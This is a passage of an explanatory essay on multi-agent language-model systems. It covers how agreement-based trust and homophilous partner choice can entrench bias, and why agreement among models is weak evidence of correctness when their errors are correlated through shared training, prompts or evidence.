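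People make the error of trusting advisers for agreeing with them. In the experiments, participants judged which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots, heard a virtual adviser's opinion, and could then revise their answer. One experiment with 46 participants varied the advisers' accuracy and their rate of agreement separately. Participants who never learned the correct answers gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them. Accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings, though it had some effect on how far participants changed their opinions. Participants who received feedback gave more weight to accuracy, but still trusted agreeing advisers more.

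Another experiment used three advisers who were all correct 70 percent of the time and agreed with the participant 58 percent of the time. One of them agreed especially often when the participant was right and confident. Without feedback, participants rated this adviser highest, though its lead over one of the other two was not statistically significant. With feedback, they rated it lowest. An adviser who agrees with people when they are already sure seems reliable but rarely tells them anything useful.

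In the simulation, agents judge one another in the same way. Each agent repeatedly decides whether the answer is A or B by combining a noisy signal with a prior, its belief about how often A is correct. A and B are correct equally often, but half of the agents start with priors that favour A and half with priors that favour B. After each decision, an agent consults one partner, revises its credence and updates its trust in that partner.

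When the agent receives no feedback, it uses its own confidence in place of the correct answer. If it is 90 percent sure, it treats a partner that agrees as 90 percent likely to be right and one that disagrees as 10 percent likely. It then moves its trust a tenth of the way towards that estimate, so from a starting value of 0.5, trust rises to 0.54 after agreement and falls to 0.46 after disagreement. An unsure agent barely changes its trust either way.

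Pescetelli and Yeung let trust develop for 500 steps while agents' priors stayed fixed. For the next 500 steps, agents also adjusted their priors, using the correct answer if they knew it and their own final verdict if they did not. Agents met partners at random in one condition and chose them in proportion to trust in the other.

With random partners, both camps tended to lose their bias and learn that A and B were equally common, even without feedback. When agents chose partners by trust, they still learned this if feedback followed every decision. But when agents perceived the signal without noise, the bias could persist even if feedback followed 80 percent of decisions. When feedback followed fewer than about 40 percent, the camps could move further apart until one believed that A was almost always correct and the other believed that B was.

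Suppose an agent's prior for A is 0.60 and, after consulting partners who also favour A, it gives the verdict A in 80 percent of cases. If its prior moves a tenth of the way towards its verdicts, the next value is on average 0.60 + 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.62. The prior rises because the agent treats the bias it shares with its partners as evidence about the world. If its partners favour B as often as A and its verdicts are evenly split, the prior falls to 0.59 on average.

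All trust in this simulation starts at 0.5, so agents first choose partners at random, without homophily. If an agent's trust later averages 0.7 for its own camp and 0.3 for an equally large rival camp, 70 percent of its partners come from its own camp, which corresponds to h = 0.4.

Agents can also avoid disagreement without choosing their partners. When feedback was rare, agents that met partners at random but discounted advice from those they distrusted had more persistent biases than agents that did not discount advice. In the reassessment formula, choosing partners reduces the chance of meeting disagreement, while discounting reduces the chance of responding to it. Randomising the pairing removes only the first effect.

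More perceptual noise weakened the effect, partly because noisy agents disagree more even with members of their own camp. Feedback on the correct answer also weakened it. Language-model agents in a debate rarely receive such feedback, so they are closer to the conditions in which the simulated camps diverged.

### Honest agents with evidence to share

Pescetelli and Yeung's agents exchange judgements, so they cannot tell a shared bias from independent evidence. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (Stein, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that exchange the evidence itself. Each of 100 agents starts with one observation that points to the true state, A, or the false one, B, and knows how reliable that observation is. Reliability averages 59 percent, so about four in ten agents start with an observation that points to B by chance.

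Agents are more likely to meet partners with similar credences. The weight an agent gives a potential partner is one minus the difference between their credences, raised to a power between 0 and 10. A power of 0 means random pairing. Suppose all observations have average reliability, so that 59 agents hold a credence of 0.59 in A and 41 hold 0.41. With a power of 10, an agent on the wrong side, with a credence of 0.41, gives each agent on the other side 14 percent of the weight it gives one on its own side (0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14). About 83 percent of its partners then come from its own side, compared with 40 percent with random pairing.

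In each encounter, one agent passes the other up to k pieces of evidence. It divides them between the two sides in proportion to its own credence and chooses its most reliable pieces for each. If its credence in A is 0.2 and k is 10, it passes on two pieces for A and eight for B, provided it has that many. It never lies, and it includes evidence against its own view. The receiver applies Bayes' rule only to pieces it did not already have, so no piece counts twice.

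In sample runs where agents could exchange a lot of evidence at a time, they all converged on the truth when paired randomly but split into camps near opposite ends of the scale when homophily was strong. When agents could exchange only a little evidence at a time, their beliefs stayed moderately accurate whether or not homophily was strong.

Stein and colleagues ran 70,000 simulations and measured each agent's *epistemic gain*, which is how far it moved from its first credence toward certainty in the truth, as a share of the total distance. In their regression, a rise of one standard deviation in homophily goes with a fall in the gain of 0.48 when k is average and 0.60 when k is one standard deviation above average. The fall is smaller for agents that start closer to the truth. In a separate regression on group averages, the harm from homophily outweighed the benefit of exchanging more evidence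 for the group that started on the wrong side, but not for the group that started on the right side.

Honest reasoning doesn't prevent the split, because an agent can only reason from the evidence it receives. Suppose an undecided agent receives the eight pieces for B and two for A described above, each 60 percent reliable. The six extra pieces for B give odds of 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, in favor of B, so the agent's credence in A falls from 0.50 to 0.08. The calculation is right for those ten pieces, but the eight-to-two ratio reflects the speaker's credence. Across the population, more pieces probably point to A than to B.

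The new credence makes the agent more similar to agents that favour B, so it meets them more often. It also makes the agent pass on more evidence for B. Once the two sides reach credences of 0.05 and 0.95, an exponent of 10 makes an agent on the other side ten billion times less likely to be chosen than one with an identical credence. Exchanging more evidence per encounter makes the sides separate faster, because agents become certain before they have met many from the other side.

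Stein and colleagues describe their agents as perfect information processors, which seems too generous. An ideal reasoner would ask how the speaker chose those ten pieces and discount a one-sided selection. These agents update as if the selection carried no information about the speaker. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's agreement result also requires agents to keep talking to the same partner until their credences match, and these agents don't. The simulation therefore shows that honest agents who follow Bayes' rule can still divide when they ignore selection, but it doesn't show that every Bayesian crowd would.

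The harm is also relative, since even in the worst conditions, exchanging evidence usually left the population somewhat better informed than at the start. The harm was smaller when first observations were more reliable, because fewer agents started out favoring the wrong view. But it persisted under several other changes, including a version where agents passed on only evidence for their own view.

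This simulation also shows why counting revisions can mislead. A like-minded partner with new evidence gives an agent a good reason to update, so agents can keep revising their credences without switching answers. Homophily may then reduce the number of agents that switch answers without reducing the number of revisions, most of which just make an agent more certain of what it already believes.

### Whether language models prefer similar partners

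In both simulations, the rules produce homophily, either directly or through trust. Language-model agents have no such rules, so researchers have tested which partners they choose, and the results conflict.

The strongest evidence for homophily comes from choices where the agent can see a label for each candidate. In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) asked four models to build social networks one member at a time. The model played a new member with one label, such as "liberal" or "conservative". It saw a list of 50 existing members, with each member's own label of the same kind and number of connections, and picked three. The researchers grew each network to 350 members and repeated every experiment 30 times.

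They measured homophily with an assortativity coefficient, which is 0 if ties form regardless of the attribute and 1 if every tie joins members who share it. If an attribute has two categories and each accounts for half of all tie ends, the coefficient equals h in the formula above, because a share (1 + h)/2 of ties then joins similar members. With GPT-4o Mini, the coefficient was close to 1 for almost every attribute. The other three models, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were less homophilous on average but still favoured similar members. Political orientation divided the networks most, and gender and education divided them least.

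In *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025) tested the role of beliefs more directly by recreating a 1966 psychology experiment. An agent discussed a topic with four others, two who agreed with it and two who did not. One agent in each pair was the same race as the first agent. The first agent then chose two of the four as companions for coffee or as colleagues for future work. Random choice would select both agents who agreed with it one time in six. GPT-3.5 selected them 93 percent of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 67 percent and Llama-3-70B 66 percent. People in the original study did so between 20 and 40 percent of the time when choosing companions and about 60 percent when choosing colleagues.

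The same models preferred political similarity to competence. In a task with no political content, agents learned about sources that differed in their political views and in how often they identified an arbitrary sentence pattern. Given a choice between a politically similar source that was right half the time and a dissimilar one that was right 80 percent of the time, the agents chose the similar source in 72 to 89 percent of cases. They had only 20 trials to learn how accurate the sources were, so some may not have known which was better. But agents that didn't know would have chosen each source about half the time, so ignorance alone can't explain the preference. Prompting the agents to consider accuracy reduced the share of cases in which they chose the similar source to between 65 and 88 percent.

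Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Birds of a Feather* that AI agents chose partners with a personality matching their own less often than expected by chance. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 each received a task and chose one of six possible partners, described as equally able but different in personality. Agents that had a personality of their own picked the matching partner in 11.1 percent of 225 trials, while random choice would give 16.7 percent.

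The comparison with chance understates the effect. Agents without an assigned personality chose mainly by task, picking the imaginative partner for creative work and the conscientious one for most other tasks. They never chose the sixth candidate, which had no marked trait. If agents with the other five personalities had made the same choices, they would have matched their own type in 20 percent of trials, because each type was equally common among the choosers. Task stereotypes therefore cannot explain a rate below chance, although Wang and colleagues suggest that they might. Most of the shortfall comes from conscientious agents, which chose a conscientious partner 29 percent of the time, while agents without an assigned personality did so 69 percent of the time. The conscientious agents generally said they wanted a partner who could supply ideas or catch errors.

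The agents also never chose the agreeable partner, which was described as readily adopting a partner's suggestions and being reluctant to disagree, in the 375 trials across both parts of the experiment. This is some evidence that an agent looking for help with a task avoids partners who will simply agree with it. However, the candidates differed in working style, not beliefs, so the experiment does not test whether an agent avoids a partner with a conflicting answer.

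Agents in the fourth study saw no list of candidate partners. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave 50 agents personas and memories but no goal, and let them post publicly, send private messages or join group conversations. The main experiment ran the same world ten times with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In every run, agents contacted many others at first, then most pairs stopped talking and a few continued.

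The agents showed no preference for partners from their own region, and connected agents were only weakly similar in personality. The emotions and traits that agents expressed in their first conversation, which Alisch and colleagues scored from activity inside the model, better predicted which pairs would last. Pairs whose expressions were both similar and unusually strong became lasting partners at 1.24 times the average rate for emotions and 1.30 times for traits. For some of the mismatched pairs, the rate fell to 0.69 and 0.59 times the average. These differences are modest, and data from the first conversation did not improve predictions that already used how much a pair talked. The pattern was absent in ten runs with Llama 4 Scout.

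| Study | What the agent could see | What it chose for | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | One social label and a number of connections per candidate | Joining a social network | Similar, strongest for politics |
| Borah and colleagues | Race, and agreement or disagreement in a discussion | Coffee, or working together | Similar beliefs |
| Wang and colleagues | A personality description | Completing a task | Different personality |
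| Alisch and colleagues | Messages from other agents | No set purpose | Similar expression, little effect of persona |

Much of the difference between these results probably comes from the information the agents were given. If a prompt tells an agent that it is liberal and lists other members as liberal or conservative, the agent has little else to base a choice on. Models are also trained on a great deal of text about people befriending others like themselves, and may reproduce that pattern when a prompt describes a social network. Alisch and colleagues explain the contrast with their own results similarly. In free conversation, an agent has to discover what others are like, and how they write may matter more than a trait in their persona.

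But a list of labels does not always produce homophily. It did not in the study by Wang and colleagues, where the labels looked like qualifications and the prompt asked for help with a task. Newer models may also be less homophilous, since the two studies that found strong homophily used older ones, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o Mini. None of the four studies varied the label, the purpose and the model separately, so they cannot show how much each contributes.

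The similarity that matters most for reassessment is whether two agents give the same answer to the question under discussion. Only Borah and colleagues let agents choose partners directly by their answers, and all three of their models tended to choose partners who agreed with them. The topics were matters of opinion, such as whether a college should abolish fraternities, and an agent checking a calculation might look for a critic instead.

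Partners can also come to agree after choosing each other for unrelated reasons. Two agents that start with conflicting views may settle their differences after hours of talking mainly to each other, and then meet little further disagreement. Alisch and colleagues did not track opinions, so we can't tell whether this happened in their lasting pairs. To conclude that partners chose each other because they agreed, a researcher would need to know what they believed when they first met.

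### Networks that experimenters impose

An experimenter can also create homophily by assigning like-minded agents to interact with each other. This shows how like-minded partners affect an agent, but not whether the agent would have chosen them.

Borah and colleagues placed agents in groups of four, all with Democratic personas or all with Republican ones, and asked them to judge whether political news items were true. The agents gave a first verdict, tried to persuade one another, were told to be open to other views, and then gave a final verdict. These uniform groups were less accurate after discussion. Groups that mixed the two personas were more accurate at the end than the average of the two kinds of uniform group, by about 7 percentage points for GPT-3.5, 10 for Qwen2.5 and 13 for Llama 3.

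The mixed groups' advantage suggests that a group's makeup matters, but differences in final accuracy alone can't show how much of that advantage came from discussion. The mixed groups were still unreliable, with the Qwen groups right 49 percent of the time and the Llama groups 54 percent on questions with two possible answers. Disagreement gives an agent a chance to find its error, but the agent still has to recognise which side is right.

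Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, varied homophily over five levels. Their agents debated whether the ship of Theseus remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced, and held opinions on a scale from 0 to 6. In each round, every agent debated with a randomly chosen neighbour. An agent moved one point closer to the neighbour's opinion if it accepted the neighbour's argument, moved one point away if it rejected the argument, and kept its opinion if it ignored the argument.

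Opinions converged more easily in networks with low homophily, while high homophily could keep the two sides apart. The outcome also depended on the model, the relative size of the two sides, and whether agents knew their neighbours' opinions.

Part of the stability under high homophily follows from the rules of the debate, which did not allow two agents with the same opinion to change it. A network with more such pairs will have fewer revisions, even if its agents are just as open to changing their minds. The experiment therefore cannot show that pairing agents with like-minded partners makes them less willing to reconsider.

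The rules alone do not guarantee the convergence under low homophily, because meeting the other side can also push agents apart. An agent that accepts 60 percent of opposing arguments and rejects 20 percent moves an average of 0.4 points closer to its opponent in each encounter, while an agent that accepts 20 percent and rejects 60 percent moves 0.4 points away. More contact brings the sides closer only if agents accept opposing arguments more often than they reject them, and this may vary between language models.

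A direct test of the claim about chosen partners would compare two copies of the same population, one in which agents choose their partners and one in which they are paired at random. Counting how often agents reassess their beliefs after a disagreement would not be enough, because the agents that still encounter disagreement when they can choose their partners may be the most open-minded ones.

Suppose half of the agents reassess after 80 percent of their disagreements and the other half after 20 percent. If beliefs are evenly split and pairing is random, agents reassess after 50 percent of all disagreements. If the more open-minded half still meets partners at random but the other half chooses like-minded partners with h = 0.8, that figure rises to 70 percent. The population with partner choice appears more open to disagreement, although no agent's tendency to reassess has changed and the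 share of all encounters that lead to reassessment has fallen from 25 to 21 percent. To avoid this error, the experimenter could assign some encounters at random in both populations and compare reassessment only in those.

### Choice on an open platform

In each of these experiments, one research team controlled the whole population. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, many people run the agents, and the agents choose whom to answer. Alisch and colleagues cite work that found unusually concentrated cores in such networks, which suggests that much of the interaction centres on a small group of accounts.

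Agents may also depart from random pairing without homophily, by choosing popular partners regardless of similarity. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert removed the social labels and showed only each member's number of connections, all four models mostly chose the members with the most. If agents on an open platform do the same, two agents that never interact or read each other's posts may still read the same few popular accounts, and their answers could then match because they share a source.

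## Independent confirmation and shared error

Keeping agents apart stops them from copying one another, but their errors may still be related because they rely on the same source or run on the same model. Agreement is *independent confirmation* only when the agents' errors don't depend on one another, so that each agent adds evidence. A *shared error* is a mistake that several agents make for a common reason. Debate adds further dependence, so the easiest case to start with is agents that have not yet read one another's answers.

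### The argument from agreement

Trust in a unanimous answer usually rests on a short argument:

1. Each agent is more likely to be right than wrong.
2. Given the true answer, the agents' errors are independent.
3. Therefore, if all the agents give the same answer, it is very probably right.

The classical form of this argument is a theorem about majority votes that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. If they all have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent given the correct option, then among groups with an odd number of voters, larger groups are more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 59 percent of the time in a group of five, 84 percent in a group of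 101, and 99.9 percent in a group of 1,001.

*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes results of this kind as the technical core of epistemic arguments for democracy. Both of Condorcet's conclusions are controversial. The paper also mentions rival theorems in which a fairly small group can be the best size, or in which even an enormous group can reach the wrong answer.

By this argument, a unanimous answer is even stronger evidence than a bare majority. Suppose five independent agents are each right on 70 percent of yes/no questions, and yes and no start out equally likely. All five are right with probability 0.7⁵, or 16.8 percent, and all five are wrong with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. A unanimous answer is therefore right with probability 16.8/(16.8 + 0.24), or 98.6 percent. Each agent that gives the same answer multiplies the odds that it is right by 7/3, so five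 agents raise the odds from even to about 69 to 1.

The agents' accuracy matters as much as their independence. If each agent is right only 30 percent of the time on a type of question, the same calculation gives a 98.6 percent probability that a unanimous answer is wrong. But developers can check an agent's average accuracy on questions with known answers, whereas they can easily assume independence without noticing.

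### What independence requires

The independence premise in Condorcet's theorem requires only that, once we know whether the defendant is guilty, one juror's opinion tells us nothing more about another's. The opinions themselves can still be correlated. As Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) explain in *Independent Opinions?*, competent jurors' opinions are correlated because the truth influences all of them. If one juror thinks the defendant is guilty, that is evidence of guilt, so the next juror is more likely to think so too.

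Anything besides the truth that influences several opinions can break this condition. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, sunny weather makes every juror think better of the defendant. Even if we know that the defendant is innocent, one juror's verdict of innocent makes it more likely that the sun is shining, and hence that the next juror will also say innocent. This can happen even if the jurors never speak to each other, because the weather is a common cause of their opinions. Causes that are relevant to the verdict, such as shared evidence, have the same effect. If all the jurors rely on the same fingerprints, they may all be wrong when the fingerprints are misleading.

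Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore consider a different premise, that opinions are independent given *all* their common causes. This is much easier to defend, provided that the jurors don't influence one another, but it no longer directly implies that large groups are reliable. If the jurors all see the same misleading fingerprints, for example, they will reach the wrong verdict even though their opinions are independent given that evidence.

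### Five agents and one source

Suppose now that the five agents answer some questions independently and on the rest all repeat the same source, which is also right 70 percent of the time. The source could be a web page they all found or a claim they all absorbed in training. If they repeat it on every question, their unanimous answer is right 70 percent of the time.

If the agents repeat a shared source on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, a unanimous answer is right 74.2 percent of the time. This is much closer to the 70 percent for agents that always share a source than to the 98.6 percent for agents that are always independent, because about 85 percent of the unanimous answers come from the shared source. Agents are always unanimous when they repeat the source, but on only 17 percent of questions when they answer independently.

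| Questions on which all five repeat one source | How often they are unanimous | Unanimous answer is right | Effective number of votes | Unanimous answer is right, if those votes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 98.6% | 5 | 98.6% |
| 10% | 25% | 87.3% | 3.57 | 95.4% |
| 50% | 59% | 74.2% | 1.67 | 80.4% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 1 | 70% |

The fourth column uses a formula from survey statistics. If n votes have an average correlation of r between their errors, their average varies as much as the average of

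n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. This is the *effective number of votes*. A correlation of 0 gives n, and a correlation of 1 gives a single vote. In the example, r equals the share of questions on which the agents repeat the source, so repeating it half the time gives 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.67. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so no panel with a correlation of 0.5 can be worth more than two votes.

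The formula measures variance, so treating its result as a number of witnesses can mislead. If 1.67 independent agents agreed, the odds would be (7/3) to the power 1.67, which gives the 80.4 percent in the table. The correct figure is 74.2 percent. An average correlation reflects how often pairs of agents err together, whereas the value of unanimity depends on how often all five err together.

### How often separate models err together

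Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, the other 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, the rate was 60 percent on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if models picked among the wrong options at random. On the larger one, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent.

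Agreement between two models is less informative when they tend to give the same wrong answers, even if they miss questions independently. Suppose each model is right on 70 percent of four-option questions, and their misses are independent. If they picked at random among the wrong options when they missed, an answer they agreed on would be right 94 percent of the time. If they gave the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the questions they both missed, that figure would fall to 90 percent. It would be lower still if they also tended to miss the same questions.

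More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. The regression for the 71-model leaderboard predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will pick the same wrong option on about 60 percent of the questions both miss, compared with about 74 percent for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points on this leaderboard and 7 on the other, where sharing a base architecture added another 8. A panel of each company's best model will therefore have less variety than one might expect from the number of companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

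Part of the effect of accuracy may come from the questions. Strong models miss fewer questions, and the ones they still miss may have an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, all the models that solved the question correctly will appear to share an error.

### What a panel is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for effective votes to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

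The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8 percent. Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94 percent. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

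All nine models were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Each item had two wrong labels, and the models all chose the same one on 29 of the 51. They all chose the right label on 290 items, so a unanimous verdict was right in 290 of 319 cases, or 90.9 percent. That is far below the more than 99.9 percent expected with independent errors, but much better than the 63.1 percent for items on which at least one model dissented.

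Some of these errors are debatable, because the human annotators often disagreed. About half of the mistakes on the 51 items were choices of "contradiction", so the models may share a stricter idea of what contradicts what. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed. It was worth 1.99 on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot replies.

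Newer models show a similar pattern on questions of law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote among the 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. The models averaged 74.6 percent individually. If their errors were independent, a majority vote among 15 models of that accuracy would be right about 98 percent of the time.

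The vote beat the average model by about ten points, and it beat 11 of the 15 models. Choosing the best model is a better strategy only if one knows which model that is, and finding out requires testing the models on questions with known answers.

Manrique and colleagues report that when models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. If this average includes questions that only one model missed, those questions inflate it, because a single model always agrees with itself. They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively know the answer. This is weak evidence of knowledge, since at least one of 15 agents guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

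Only five questions were missed by all 15 models. Not all of these shared errors reflect a false belief about the law, because the question itself can also contribute to an error. One question referred to a resolution that the prompt did not include. In two others, the correct option was "both" or "none", but models tended to choose a more concrete answer.

### Common training

Copies of one model have all their training in common. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured what this does to their errors, using questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into three parts:

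error = model's overall bias + model's typical deviation on this question + remainder.

The first two parts are the same for every copy of a model that answers the question. Only the remainder varies between copies, so averaging their answers can cancel out only that part. If the true number is ten million and a model's copies scatter around one hundred thousand, a larger team will settle more firmly on one hundred thousand.

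Each copy's error consisted of a deviation that all copies shared and a remainder. The remainders of two copies were almost uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.03, depending on the model), so in that sense the copies were independent. But the remainder made up only about 9 percent of the variance in errors across questions, and the shared deviation made up the other 91 percent. Thirty copies were therefore equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.10 independent votes. Teams of 30 reduced the error of a single agent by a median of 1.7 percent. The reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent if the answers had been unbiased on each question as well as independent.

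Using different models helped only a little. The errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.591, and thirty answers with that correlation would carry as much information as 1.65 independent answers. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with teams of copies of those models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as if pulled towards about a million. This tendency explained a median of only 17 percent of the variance in the models' deviations across questions, and different models still erred on the same questions after Fortuna and Bertalanič adjusted for it.

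Similar training texts are a natural explanation for the errors that different companies' models share, but these measurements don't prove it. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that the wording of the questions or mistakes in the answer key could also cause shared errors. They flagged 5.5 percent of the questions because the key may be wrong. Removing those questions changed the average shared error per question by only about 5 percent, so a faulty key is probably not the main cause.

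The same uncertainty applies to *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), which tested four models on ten features of each of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 items, or 5.7 percent. If their errors had been independent and equally likely on every item, each model would have had to be wrong on nearly half the items to produce that many shared errors. The models may have learned the same mistaken generalisations about writing systems, but a set of especially misleading items could also explain the result.

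### Common prompts

Agents that run on different models can still receive the same instructions. Fortuna and Bertalanič accidentally tested the effect of this in their experiments, because some models ran with an older prompt in some runs and a revised one in others, and every agent in a team used the same version. The remaining errors of two teammates correlated at up to 0.65 when Fortuna and Bertalanič compared each answer with the model's average over all runs, but the correlation almost vanished when they used the average for the same run. The teammates therefore shared an error that came from their run, and with it the prompt. In the six models affected, this shared error accounted for up to 11 percent of the variance, much less than the model's own deviation on each question.

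Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for shared causes of error by checking whether a model's errors on different questions rise and fall together. They did when all the questions in one pass through the test used the same random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt, but not when the model drew every answer independently. A set of examples can therefore make a whole batch of answers better or worse at once. Five agents given the same examples would presumably share this effect, although Ali compared errors across questions rather than across agents.

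Rewording the prompt made almost no difference to Kohli's panel of nine models. The panel was worth between 2.15 and 2.18 independent votes after a change of wording, a reversed order of labels or a higher sampling temperature, and 1.94 when the models reasoned step by step before answering. The correlation therefore didn't depend on one particular wording. But all nine models received the same new prompt each time, so the experiment didn't test giving each model its own. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each agent its own prompt, and their teams improved, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of changes they had tested.

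### Common evidence

Agents with different training and prompts can still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence. For example, five agents might read one document that points to the right answer on 75 percent of questions. Each agent interprets it correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, so each is right with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent, as before. When all five agree, they are right 75 percent of the time. Twenty agents that agree are also right 75 percent of the time, because additional readers can correct one another's misreadings but not errors in the document.

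This example also shows why it isn't enough to account for every common cause. The five agents' errors are independent given the document, but the document misleads them on a quarter of the questions. On those questions each agent is right only 10 percent of the time, so the premise that every agent is better than chance fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in their working paper *Jury Theorems* that there is a fundamental tension of this kind between voters' independence and their competence.

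Evidence can mislead agents even if every piece is true. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents sets of true social-media posts about six news events. They had chosen the posts to make a rumour seem plausible, although no single post established it. One set mentioned hostages in a Sydney café and also a count of 13 people. Most agents concluded there were 13 hostages, a claim that appeared in none of the posts.

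For each of 1,090 rumours, five agents read the same posts in separate runs, without seeing one another's conclusions. A majority of the five accepted between 59.6 and 75.0 percent of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another agent, which reviewed the posts and all five reports, still accepted between 57.7 and 69.5 percent. The evidence did not justify these conclusions, though some of the rumours may turn out to be true. The agents' agreement added nothing to the evidence in the posts.

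The five agents in each group also ran on the same model, so common training could explain part of their agreement. But of the 14 models tested, from four families, 12 accepted more than 65 percent of the rumours overall. Hu and colleagues also tested the effect of removing one post from each set, using six models. Removing the most influential post reversed an accepting verdict for 15.5 percent of the sets on average, compared with 4.8 percent when they removed another post at random. The shared posts were therefore at least part of the cause. Since the researchers picked posts that would mislead, the acceptance rates don't show how often agents make this mistake with ordinary news.

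### Easy questions and misleading ones

Agents' errors can also be correlated for a fairly harmless reason, which is that some questions are harder than others. Agents are all more likely to be wrong on the hard questions, so their errors tend to coincide even if nothing else connects them. Suppose each of five agents is right 90 percent of the time on one half of the questions and can only guess on the other half. Their average accuracy is again 70 percent, and their errors have a correlation of 0.19. Yet a unanimous answer is right 95.2 percent of the time, because agents that are guessing rarely all make the same guess. With twenty agents, it is right more than 99.99 percent of the time.

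The formula gives these five agents 2.84 effective votes. Treating those votes as independent would imply that a unanimous answer is right only 91.7 percent of the time, so the formula understates the value of agreement here, whereas it overstated it for agents that repeat a source. The value of agreement depends on how agents behave on the questions they find hard. Unanimity is still strong evidence if their wrong answers scatter, but not if they tend to give the same wrong answer, as with the misleading document.

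Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much item difficulty explains the correlation between language models. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and both papers used data from the same two leaderboards. They fitted a statistical model that gives each language model an ability and each item a difficulty, then measured the correlation that remained. With difficulty included, most of the correlation disappeared, and some pairs of models appeared slightly less alike than independent models would.

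But the statistical model has to infer difficulty from the same language models' answers. If they all share a misconception, they all miss the question, and the statistical model treats it as hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by first analysing OpenAI's models alone. Difficulty seemed to explain almost all the errors those models shared. When the researchers added other companies' models, which got some of the missed questions right, a correlation between the OpenAI models' errors appeared. For the smaller leaderboard, they conclude that the data can't settle the matter. On the larger one, which has more varied models, they found clusters that matched the models' developers better than the models' subject strengths, and they take this as evidence of some real dependence.

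They also prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some set of hidden question properties makes the models look independent. Whether errors count as independent therefore depends on which properties an analyst chooses to account for.

Adjusting for difficulty in this way goes too far for someone deciding whether to trust an agreed answer. Jo and colleagues treat every answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that attracts most models counts as a difficult item. The adjustment therefore attributes the models' shared error to the question's difficulty, even though shared error is what makes agreement misleading. This may be right for deciding whether companies' models resemble each other too closely, but it can't restore the argument that agreement is evidence of correctness, because a user who sees five matching answers usually can't tell whether the question was easy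 or had one tempting wrong answer.

Kohli used disagreement among the human annotators to measure difficulty, rather than inferring it from the models. Sorting the items into three levels of difficulty explained 6.8 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of simulated independent judges, and sorting them into ten levels explained 13.5 percent. These figures may be too low, because questions that divide people are not necessarily hard for language models. Even so, most of the panel's shortfall occurred among items that people found about equally hard.

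## What agreement is worth after agents have read one another

Once agents read one another's answers, some of them may agree only because they followed the others. But an agent that reads a correct proof and accepts it has done what it should, and its agreement may still be evidence that the answer is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the agent would have been to reject the proof if it had been wrong.

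### Agreement from a reader

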